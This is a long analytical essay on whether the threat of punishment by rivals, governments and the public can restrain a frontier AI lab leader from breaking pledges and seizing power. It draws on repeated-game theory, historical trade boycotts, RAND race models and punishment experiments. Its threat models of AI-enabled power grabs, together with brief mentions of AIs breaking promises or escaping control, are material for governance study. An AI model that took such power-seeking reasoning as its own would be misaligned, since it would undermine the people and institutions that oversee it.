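# Whether repeated interaction and the power to punish persist after transformative AI

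## The final-period argument and the reply to it

People usually have a selfish reason to keep their word, because they expect to deal with the same people again and those people can punish a broken promise. According to the final-period argument, this reason vanishes for the head of a leading AI company just before transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Once such AI exists, the argument goes, there will be no later dealings in which anyone could punish a betrayal. The reply is that a new technology, however powerful, does not in itself remove the rivals, governments and voters who could punish it.

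Suppose a lab leader (the person or small group in charge of a frontier AI company) has promised the government and the public never to use the company's best model to gain political power. For years the leader gives up nothing by keeping the promise, because no model is good enough to gain power with. Then the company builds one that can run a political campaign, break into computer networks and find loopholes in a constitution, and for some weeks nobody outside the company knows how good it is. Does the leader still have a selfish reason to keep the promise?

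The example is invented, but companies do make promises of this kind. OpenAI's charter commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company would resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Altman also promised openness about when and why OpenAI's principles change, which leaves the company room to revise the pledge. Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) counts AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power, though Amodei himself heads one, Anthropic. The essay suggests that companies publicly commit not to do things such as stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without answering to anyone. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's unease that so much power had come to a few companies "almost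 overnight, almost by accident".

### Working back from the last round

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when no court or other outsider upholds it. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, states that a party quits such an agreement if and only if the gain from quitting now exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. Much of that value comes from reputation, meaning what others expect of someone given their past conduct. A later chapter of the same title (Telser, 2009) opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler need not keep faith when "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

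The final period is the last round of dealings, after which nothing a player does can bring reward or punishment. Its effect reaches further back than one might expect, and a small game shows why. A company and a government have a deal. The company uses its model only as agreed, and the government leaves the company free to operate. In each round both sides decide, at the same moment, whether to keep the deal or break it. Breaking it is defection, which in the wider debate covers any broken commitment or grab for power that others would want to punish. The payoffs in each round, with the company's first, are these:

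| | Government keeps the deal | Government breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The company and the government play exactly three rounds, and both know it. In round three, neither has any future cooperation to protect. If the government keeps the deal, the company gets 4 points by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the government breaks the deal, the company gets 1 point by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. The company therefore gets one point more by breaking the deal, whatever the government does. The same is true for the government, so both break it.

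The government cannot deter the company from defecting in round two by threatening to end cooperation, because the company knows the government will defect in round three whatever happens. The threat would work if the government were otherwise going to cooperate in round three, since the company would gain one point by breaking the deal in round two (4 instead of 3) but lose two in round three (1 instead of 3). Without an effective threat, both defect in round two. Both then defect in round one as well, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Each side ends with 3 points, when keeping the deal throughout would have given each of them 9.

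This is backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general version: with any known number of rounds, constant defection is the only outcome in which every threat is one the players would carry out. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ties the result to a game whose length is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

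The final-period argument assumes a lot of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one player gives even a modest chance to the other being a simple reciprocator, who cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, both can rationally cooperate until close to the end. Real players do something similar. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzes five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and reports a new one. In most versions, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. Yet in games of eight or ten rounds, cooperation in the first round rose as subjects gained experience. They learned to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, and they switched earlier as they played more games. This change was slow enough that, in simulations, some cooperation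 remained even after long experience when the payoffs favored it.

So experiments with real people give little support to the claim that a known last round ruins cooperation from the start, at least in longer games, but they do support the claim that cooperation collapses in the last round. The final-period argument depends only on that last-round collapse. The slow unraveling of cooperation matters less here, because the subjects learned it by playing the same game repeatedly, and a lab leader will approach transformative AI only once. Nobody knows when the last round will come, or whether there will be one.

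The argument also covers only one motive for keeping a promise, the fear of later punishment. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues similarly that keeping promises is useful among those who will make deals repeatedly, and that an AI need not have anything like human honor to make it keep its word when the deals stop. Humans often do have such honor, so a lab leader might keep the promise out of decency, even with no prospect of punishment. Repeated-game reasoning cannot settle how many leaders would, because that depends on their character.

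### What actually has to end

"The end" can mean several things in this debate, and people slide from one to another.

Last rounds can occur without any breakthrough in AI, because careers and companies end. An executive who expects the board to fire them next month may treat this month as a last round. But courts can still fine or imprison executives after they leave for what they did in the job, and such penalties have long been a partial remedy for this problem.

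Formal models often end when a technology arrives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players deciding whether to race toward superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and assumes that the race ends when one of them builds it. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the loser might in reality continue and build a superintelligence too, which would change both players' strategies. The endpoint is a simplifying assumption, so it isn't evidence that the players would stop interacting at that point.

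Alternatively, other people can lose the power to respond. Only this creates a final period in the sense that the three-round game requires. If courts still operate the day after the breakthrough, rivals are still a few months behind, and foreign governments still have their armies, then the game continues because others can still respond.

The reply therefore disputes a factual premise of the final-period argument rather than its logic. The premise is that everyone else will lose their power when the technology arrives, and it might be true. Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to design the next and the leader's head start grows until nobody can catch up. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a nonprofit that gives career advice, observes that people whose power is secure could go back on their good intentions with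 "no repercussions". It also says that power might stay spread out, because the feedback from AI improving AI could be weak and because people who hold power today will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

Another difference from the textbook game, where the rules fix the number of rounds, is that a lab leader's defection could itself end the game. A leader who breaks the promise and gains total control faces no next round, but one who tries and fails still has to deal with everyone else. The choice therefore depends on the break-even chance, which is the probability of gaining decisive control above which an attempt has a higher expected payoff than restraint. Ordinary repeated-game reasoning still applies in full to smaller betrayals, such as a company quietly using its model to tilt one regulatory vote, because they don't remove any of the other players.

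### Decisive and shared outcomes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets large enough for an actor to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis). In a *decisive outcome*, a single actor ends with near-total control, so nobody is left who could punish it. In a *shared outcome*, also called multipolar, several actors keep enough power to hurt one another. The final-period argument describes decisive outcomes correctly, but its premise is false in shared ones.

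A decisive advantage is hard to achieve. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. The essay's more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz admits outsiders have little to gain there, so nobody has tried very hard.

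The island example also counts against the reply, because it shows that a weak actor may be able to resist domination without being able to punish. The Sentinelese can repel a landing party, but they cannot punish anyone in Delhi for breaking a promise. A front-runner (the company, state or bloc that is ahead in AI) could therefore fall well short of world domination and still have little to fear from most of the people it has made promises to.

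It also matters who shares power. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized even the most powerful government would still face the rest of the world. This helps foreign states but does little for the citizens of the country concerned. Amodei describes a world of several AI-armed powers, none able to overpower the others, each repressing a population that has no powerful AI of its own. In that world, the repeated game continues between governments but may be over between each government and its own people.

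### Who could punish, and what it takes

A sanctioning partner is anyone who deals with the defector again and can punish the defection. For a lab leader, these could be rival labs, the home state, foreign states, employees, investors, and the public.

Rival labs can abandon any joint restraint and race. The home state can use its courts, police and government contracts, and as a last resort it can take over the company. Foreign states can impose sanctions or go further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's destabilizing AI project. Employees can refuse, resign or talk to the press, and investors can withhold the money for the next data center. The public can vote, strike or buy elsewhere.

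For later punishment to restrain a lab leader, four conditions have to hold, and they are the test for all the evidence on the question:

1. The partners survive as independent powers.
2. They learn of the defection.
3. They have the means to punish it.
4. They choose to use those means.

Decisive and shared outcomes differ in whether independent actors who could punish a defector survive. A parliament or rival company that still exists on paper but takes orders from the defector is not independent and will not punish the defector.

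Defection is harder to detect when a company keeps its best models internal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) studies two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, while a shared risk of disaster grows if capabilities outrun safety. The threat of all-out racing later can give both firms a reason to hold back now. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. The rival in the paper does eventually find out, but a lab leader with a fast enough AI model might hope that by then it will be too late for the rival to respond.

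A partner can lose the means to punish while formally staying in place. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and warns that AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Employees cannot do much by resigning if their company no longer needs them. Amodei argues that states will be able to defend themselves against AI-driven drones or hacking only if they have comparably powerful AI, and he doubts that even nuclear weapons would reliably deter an opponent who had it.

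The partners must also want to act. Punishment requires the punisher to give something up, and a threat that nobody would carry out has no effect, as the government's empty threat in round two showed. A state that depends on its leading AI company for defense and tax revenue has strong reasons to accept an apology instead of punishing it. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI giants. The government still has the legal power to do so, but the proposal is quietly dropped after economic models project that China would overtake the country.

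A partner could and would punish only if all four conditions hold for it. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all four would hold together only about 41 percent of the time. With five such partners, each independent of the rest, the chance that at least one could and would punish rises to about 93 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and their weakest assumption is independence. A betrayal that the company hides from its rivals is probably hidden from voters too, and a decisive outcome removes all five partners at once.

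## What repeated-game models require for restraint

The lab leader's choice reduces to a formula for the break-even chance, the probability of success above which the leader does better by trying for decisive control than by showing restraint.

### The break-even chance

The leader gets c points in each period of restraint. The points stand for income, influence and whatever else the leader values about running a company that keeps its word. If the leader attempts to take decisive control, it gets g points in that period. From the next period on, it gets V points per period if the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability p, and s points per period if the attempt fails and the others punish it. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value of a point in the next period relative to a point now.

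A payment of c in every period, starting now, has a total value of c/(1 − d), so this is the value of restraint. The value of an attempt is g + d[pV + (1 − p)s]/(1 − d). Restraint is better if

p < [c − (1 − d)g − ds] / [d(V − s)]

and the right-hand side is the break-even chance.

With the invented values c = 10, g = 20, s = 2, V = 50 and d = 0.9, restraint is worth 100 points. A failed attempt is worth 38, of which 20 come at once and 18 from all later periods. A successful attempt is worth 470. Failure leaves the leader 62 points worse off than restraint, and success is 432 points better than failure, so the leader does better by trying only if they put the chance of success above 62/432, or about 14 percent.

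The result moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Situation | Value of restraint | Value of a failed attempt | Value of a successful attempt | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 38 | 470 | 14% |
| Weak punishment (s = 8) | 100 | 92 | 470 | 2% |
| Smaller prize (V = 20) | 100 | 38 | 200 | 38% |
| A rival may take control first (10% per period) | 53 | 29 | 470 | 5.5% |

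Weak punishment undermines restraint the most. A leader who keeps 8 of the usual 10 points per period after a failed attempt loses almost nothing by trying. Above about 8.9 points, even an attempt that is certain to fail leaves the leader better off, because the one-off gain of 20 outweighs the later losses. Harsher punishment helps, but less than one might hope. If failure left the leader with −10 points in every later period (s = −10), through prison for instance, an attempt would still break even with only about a 31 percent chance of success.

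The odds a person needs also depend on how much they value the prize. Someone who already has money and status and no great wish to rule might value total control only twice as much as an ordinary career, and would need much better odds to try for it. If success is impossible (p = 0), restraint yields 100 points and an attempt yields 38.

The last row of the table adds a 10 percent chance in each period that a rival takes control and leaves the leader with nothing. A leader who keeps the promise faces this risk, as does one whose attempt has failed, but a leader who has already won does not. The risk nearly halves the value of restraint without changing the value of winning, so the break-even chance falls from 14 percent to about 5.5 percent, even though the leader is no greedier than before.

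Patience usually favors keeping promises, but here it can have the opposite effect. When the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the break-even chance without the rival rises from 14 percent to 16.5 percent, and it can't exceed one in six however patient the leader is. With the rival, it falls from 5.5 percent to about 1 percent, because a very patient leader cares most about the distant future, and in this example only the winner has a distant future.

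### Whose estimate counts

The p in the formula is the leader's own estimate of the chance of success if they try. People who are reassured that power will probably stay shared are usually thinking instead of the overall chance of a decisive outcome, which can be low simply because few leaders try.

A likely shared outcome is not enough for restraint. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that anybody tries for a decisive outcome, and a 30 percent chance that an attempt would succeed. The chance of a decisive outcome is then 10 percent, and the chance of a shared outcome is 90 percent. A lab leader could agree with all these figures and still make an attempt, because 30 percent is about twice the 14 percent chance of success needed to break even.

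A leader's estimate can also be wrong. A rival that could defeat any attempt but keeps its strength secret deters nobody, because leaders decide based on what they believe beforehand. If five leaders each form their own estimate, one optimist is enough for an attempt, so deterrence has to convince the most confident of them.

### What the folk theorem promises

Game theorists know most about games that no player can win permanently. Suppose the three-round game between the company and the government had no fixed end, and both sides threatened to stop cooperating forever after a breach. A company that broke the deal would gain one point in that round (4 instead of 3) and lose two in every later round (1 instead of 3). The threat is enough to deter a breach whenever the discount factor is at least one third.

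The folk theorem generalizes this. Any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce can arise in equilibrium if it gives every player more than their minimax payoff, the players are patient enough, and the game has no fixed end. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on them when they respond as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the theorem for players who discount the future and who carry out a threat only when doing so is in their own interest. Their result always holds for two players, but with three or more it needs an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment.

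The extra condition is there because holding a player to their minimax payoff may also hurt the punishers, who would then rather not do it. This difficulty matters a good deal for AI. One solution is to punish the defector only long enough to wipe out the gain, and to punish anyone who fails to take part, including those who fail to punish earlier shirkers. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that the punishments may have to get harsher and harsher as this chain goes on, which is a problem when players discount the future.

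An uncertain end date has the same effect as greater impatience. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, players multiply their discount factor by 0.9, and cooperation can continue as long as the product stays above the threshold.

Restraint can also survive a fixed end. Benoît and Krishna (1998) derived the folk theorems for finite and infinite games from a single result, in which the game's length matters less than whether players can still threaten each other severely enough in its final stretch. In the three-round game they cannot, but if its last round had both a good stable outcome and a bad one, the players could reward earlier cooperation with the good one.

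The theorem shows that restraint can be an equilibrium among patient players, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the same game. The theorem can't be used to predict which of the two a group of companies and governments will end up in. The threshold for cooperation can also be abrupt. In one example from Fudenberg and Maskin, players with a discount factor below one half defect in every round of every equilibrium, but at exactly one half full cooperation becomes possible.

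### When the game can change for good

An ordinary repeated game has the same options and payoffs in every round, but in real rivalries these change as technology, capital and military strength build up. In a stochastic game, the payoffs in each round depend on a state of the world, such as who has which technology, and the players' actions help to change that state. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to these games.

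The extension applies to a power grab only if the game is irreducible. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) describes Dutta's result as one about irreducible games, in which the other players can eventually return the game to any earlier state, whatever one player does. The current state then has little influence on the distant future, and patient players can punish a defector much as they would in an ordinary repeated game. One of the paper's examples is a market in which firms gain know-how with every sale and lose it through "organizational forgetting", so a firm can get far ahead but cannot make its lead permanent.

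A lead in AI that erodes through copying, hiring and theft would fit this description, but decisive control would not, because it is an absorbing state, one that the game can enter and never leave. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that any one-shot game is equivalent to the first period of an infinite game that then moves straight into an absorbing state. A game can therefore be formally infinite but effectively end after one move. They add that absorbing states can support backward-induction arguments that have no real counterpart in ordinary infinitely repeated games. The final-period argument is one of these, and it is valid in a game that can reach an absorbing state.

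Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when a permanent change is possible. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, proved a folk theorem that allows absorbing states, such as when the first firm to reach a breakthrough "might permanently capture the market". The players act often and the state changes rarely, as when firms adjust research spending every day and breakthroughs come once in years. What the players can sustain then depends on the state they are in. A threat has to be effective within the time and payoffs that remain before the next change, and it has to leave every player a reason to go along at each point.

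In the break-even formula, too, restraint holds for some values of p and fails for others, and where it fails, more patience does not restore it. With the starting numbers, ordinary deterrence works on a lab leader who has a 3 percent chance of decisive control. It no longer works on the same leader two model generations later if that chance has risen to 25 percent, even though every rival, court and parliament still exists.

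### Why punishers forgive

So far we have taken s, the leader's payoff after a failed attempt, as given. But other people choose it after the attempt has failed. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object to the standard threat to end cooperation forever because it hurts the innocent party as well as the guilty one. Once somebody has cheated, both sides would gain by agreeing to resume cooperation. If both sides can foresee that agreement, the threat does little to deter cheating.

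When players can talk after every round, an agreement survives only if they would not both want to renegotiate it. An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never requires a course of play that both players like less than another course the same equilibrium allows. Permanent mutual defection as a punishment for one breach fails this test, since both players would prefer to go back to cooperating.

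The central theorem gives two conditions that a punishment must meet. While it lasts, the defector must get less than under cooperation, even if they respond as well as they can. The punisher must get at least as much as under cooperation, so that they gain nothing by calling it off.

The game between the company and the government has a punishment like that. After the company breaks the deal, it has to keep the deal for one round while the government breaks it, and then both return to normal. The company gets 0 in the punishment round. The government gets 4, one more than usual, so it has no reason to forgive early. The company accepts the bad round because refusing would only postpone the return to 3 points per round. A discount factor of one third is enough for both steps, as it is for the threat to stop cooperating forever.

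In practice this favors penalties that pay the punisher, such as fines, damages, or a contract that goes to a competitor with an equally good product. A threat to shut down the country's leading AI company is nominally much larger but much less believable, because the government depends on that company. Forgiveness of this kind raises s from 2 to 8 and cuts the break-even chance from 14 percent to 2 percent.

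Renegotiation may not limit cooperation much between two players. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that almost every finite two-player game has an equilibrium that is both efficient and weakly renegotiation-proof if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's proof and supplied a correct proof under slightly stricter conditions, so the main idea still holds.

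The harder requirement to meet is that the defector accept its punishment. The company in the example submits to the bad round because it wants the later rounds of cooperation. A front-runner that expects to need nobody in a year has no reason to submit, so the government must be able to impose the penalty by law or other means.

### One merchant leaving, or all of them

When there are many potential punishers, each may be too small to deter anyone alone. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, studied this problem with a repeated-game model and the records of medieval trade. The rulers of trading cities promised foreign merchants safety, but were tempted to rob them, or let others rob them, once they had arrived with their goods. The merchants had no army, so they could punish a ruler only by staying away, which deprived him of the taxes they paid.

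A later book chapter on the same model, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why the prospect of losing a cheated merchant's future taxes is not enough to restrain a ruler. The total value of trade grows with the number of merchants up to the most efficient level and then declines. At that level, one merchant more or less makes no difference to the total, so when a single cheated merchant leaves, the ruler loses no revenue and saves the cost of protecting that merchant. A ruler in a flourishing city therefore always gains by cheating a few people, however patient the ruler is. This holds even if ten others hear of each case and stay away too, because the ruler can cheat so few that the loss remains negligible.

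If a guild can call on all the merchants to leave, the ruler must instead weigh the savings from cheating against everyone's future taxes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a full boycott deters the ruler as long as the tax exceeds the cost of protection by at least one ninth of that cost, which is an easy condition to meet.

However, a boycott becomes harder to sustain as trade shrinks. Each merchant who still comes is worth more to the ruler, so the ruler's promise to treat boycott-breakers well becomes believable. Guilds therefore needed some way to keep their own members from breaking the boycott.

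The chapter's best example is Bruges. In 1280 German merchants, along with most other foreigners, moved their business from Bruges to Aardenburg to protest mistreatment. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges respected the rights of the other foreign merchants but promptly ignored the agreement when dealing with the Germans. The Italians and Spaniards had strong organizations, while the German office in Bruges could bind only Germans who were in town.

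The German towns learned to enforce their boycotts more effectively. In 1284 they boycotted Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers and expelled Bremen from all German trading offices abroad because its merchants refused to join the boycott. Norway starved and made amends. The Germans boycotted Bruges alone from 1307 to 1309, and Bruges kept its word afterwards. During the boycott of 1358, Bruges offered Cologne trade privileges to abandon the other towns, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

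Forgiving too early can expose traders to further losses, as happened in Genoa's dealings with Tabriz, in Persia. Tabriz's ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese in 1340, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later the ruler promised compensation and good treatment, Genoa lifted the embargo, and its traders flocked back. Robbers then took goods worth 200,000 lire and killed many of the traders. When a later ruler invited the Genoese back without offering solid guarantees, they stayed away.

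Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) dispute parts of this account in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*. They show that whether individual withdrawal fails depends on how the model counts the ruler's savings from cheating. If the ruler saves only the extra cost of protecting the last few merchants, rather than the average cost, individual withdrawal works exactly as well as a boycott. The original result still holds if the ruler profits by seizing goods, as at Tabriz. The paper also argues that guilds did not need to coerce their members. In its model, the guild demands compensation and trade resumes once the city has paid, so each merchant gains by holding out. This is close to Farrell and Maskin's point that a credible punishment benefits the punisher.

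The history is contested too. Von der Fehr and Harbord report Dessí and Ogilvie's view that guilds often colluded with rulers to restrict trade and share the profits, at everyone else's expense. If so, an organization strong enough to punish a ruler can also make a private deal with one.

A lab leader with millions of customers is in the ruler's position. One customer who cancels a subscription, or one engineer who resigns, does the company almost no harm, and the company can treat its most important clients well while breaking its promises to the rest. The punishment for a defection therefore depends less on how many people disapprove than on whether they have a body that can detect the breach, call for a joint response and keep its members from accepting a better offer.

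### Two models of a race between the United States and China

The research organization RAND has published two game-theoretic models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each model has two players, either the United States and China or two countries like them.

In the basic model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives B as the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm H, which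 covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation and loses H. If the gain exceeds H, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although both would prefer that neither did. If H exceeds the gain, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which both hold back or both accelerate, and each country does what it expects the other to do.

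With the illustrative values A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, a country gains 12 points by accelerating alone. The countries still race if the shared harm is 5, but a shared harm of 15 makes mutual restraint stable without any threat of later punishment. If the follower got 80 instead of 40, the gain would shrink to 4, and a harm of 5 would be enough. So a shared outcome also supports restraint when countries expect to do nearly as well from second place, because they then have little reason to race.

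Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, which happens with a fixed probability per round and ends the game. Until then, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Under grim trigger, both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This strategy sustains restraint if AGI is unlikely in any given round and interim returns are better when both hold back than when both race.

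This example uses the numbers above with a harm of 5 and adds interim returns. In each round, each country earns 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is worth 97 points and defection 86. At 50 percent, restraint is worth 73 and defection 74, so the agreement fails.

Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, an agreement could seem stable for years and then break down as AGI approaches. Countries that foresee the breakdown have less reason to hold back in the meantime, so a weaker version of the last-round problem returns.

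Like the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, this one ends when the technology arrives, so it covers how long restraint can last during the race but not retaliation afterwards.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the single-round version, cooperation between the two countries would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilizing weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring, followed by repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse.

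Repeated play can make things worse, because the folk theorem permits hostile equilibria as well as friendly ones. Repetition helps only if the players can use later rounds to reward restraint. If they use them mainly to build on an earlier advantage, a longer game raises the stakes of falling behind. Wonder weapons similarly raise the stakes in the break-even formula, by increasing both the prize and the danger that a rival wins it first.

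Root finds that the two countries may come to cooperate on nonproliferation when the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both, such as misuse, AI that escapes human control, or the spread of dangerous systems. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that fears harm to both sides may also hold back, even if it expects to win the race and face no retaliation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion about shared harm. In its nuclear comparison case, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because the side that waits survives as long as the other side can strike back. In its AGI race, the first country to get an AGI that obeys it dominates the other completely, so there is no second strike. The size of a possible disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy, because the model assumes that waiting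 does not make the disaster less likely. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the harm disappears if both countries hold back. Whether shared danger can restrain a front-runner depends on whether it believes that holding back would make the world safer or would only let someone else take the same risk.

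## Experiments that give partners the power to punish or take it away

Players in game-theoretic models usually punish only when they gain from it, and they keep a deal only when breaking it would leave them worse off. Real people often punish when they gain nothing from it and keep deals they would benefit from breaking. Experimenters can measure how far people depart from the models by letting subjects retaliate in one version of a game and not in another.

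### Splitting money with and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player can't reject the split. According to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth*, responders in the ultimatum game reject offers of 20 percent or less more than half the time, even though rejecting costs them money.

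Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the dictator and ultimatum games with $5 or $10 to split. Dictators gave significantly less than ultimatum proposers offered, so a taste for fairness can't fully explain generous ultimatum offers. Doubling the money did not change this. More than half of the dictators still gave something, even though the recipient couldn't reject the split.

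Later experiments give a better idea of how much the threat of rejection affects giving. *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* reports that ultimatum proposers offer about 40 percent of the money on average. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2025) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators give about 28 percent. So roughly 70 percent of the giving remains when the recipient can't reject the offer.

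Dictators vary widely around that average. About 36 percent give nothing, while 17 percent give half and 5 percent give everything. In ultimatum games, proposers rarely offer the smallest possible amount. Removing the veto therefore seems to change little for many people, but it lets about one in three keep everything.

When there are several lab leaders, the selfish third matters more than the average, because one defector is enough. If five leaders were a random draw from the people in these experiments, the chance that all five would give something without a threat would be only about 11 percent. But lab leaders are not a random draw, and keeping $10 is very different from seizing power.

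### Paying to punish a free rider

Ultimatum games last one round, so they can't separate the power to punish from the prospect of meeting again. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, varied both. They put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student got 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens and the group received 1.6 in total. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each student ended the round with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

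Each student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in one order or the other, and knew in advance when each set would end. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what the others in their group had contributed and could then pay for penalty points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more. Some groups stayed together, while the experimenters reshuffled others every round. The students earned $34 on average for about two hours.

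The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were these:

| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same group throughout** | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| **New group every round** | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Strangers who could punish contributed more than long-term partners who could not (11.5 tokens against 7.5). At least in this experiment, the power to punish raised contributions more than the prospect of meeting again did, though contributions were highest when people had both.

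In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of the students contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. The high contributions with punishment conflict with the final-period argument. Under that argument, a selfish player would never punish in the tenth round, because punishing costs tokens and no later round remains in which better behavior could repay them. By backward induction, nobody should then punish or contribute in any round.

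They had good reason to expect punishment. Students in these groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 penalty points. Suppose three members put in 20 tokens each and the fourth puts in none. The free rider earns 44 tokens but loses 68 percent of them to the average penalty, ending with about 14. Contributing 20 tokens would have brought 32. If the other three assign seven points between them, they pay about 8 tokens in total. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishers' willingness to pay to anger, which makes a threat credible even when carrying it out brings no material benefit.

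A known last round does not ruin cooperation if the others can still respond to what happens in it. Courts, for example, can still punish a lab leader for what happened in the last month of the job. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Embrey and colleagues studied, by contrast, a player could answer a defection only by defecting in a later round, and cooperation collapsed at the end.

Punishing is expensive, and in many short experiments it cost more than the extra cooperation brought in. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that these games were too short for the gains to show. They ran the game for 50 rounds, and groups with punishment earned much more than groups without it (Bryner, *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*). Once free riders knew that punishers were around, the threat alone was usually enough. *The benefits of punishment* (University of Nottingham,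 2008) presents this as a reason to use punishment rather than rewards to get colleagues to do their share.

Earnings then fell sharply in the fiftieth round. Some players took chances and others punished with impunity, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. Gächter thinks we can learn little about real interactions from this ending. His view is fair for office colleagues, who seldom know which day will be their last together, but less so for a lab leader who believes a particular model will settle everything.

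People may also choose to live under the threat of punishment. In *Voting with Feet* (2009), subjects could move repeatedly between a community with punishment and one without. The community with punishment grew and came to cooperate fully, while the other emptied. A company that needs partners has a similar reason to remain punishable, since partners will prefer to deal with a company they can punish.

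### Weak, misdirected and unannounced punishment

Punishment must do enough damage to sustain cooperation. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) cites earlier work in which cooperation rose steadily with the damage that each unit spent on punishment did to its target, and broke down when the damage was too small. This matches the break-even formula, where weak punishment does the most to undermine restraint.

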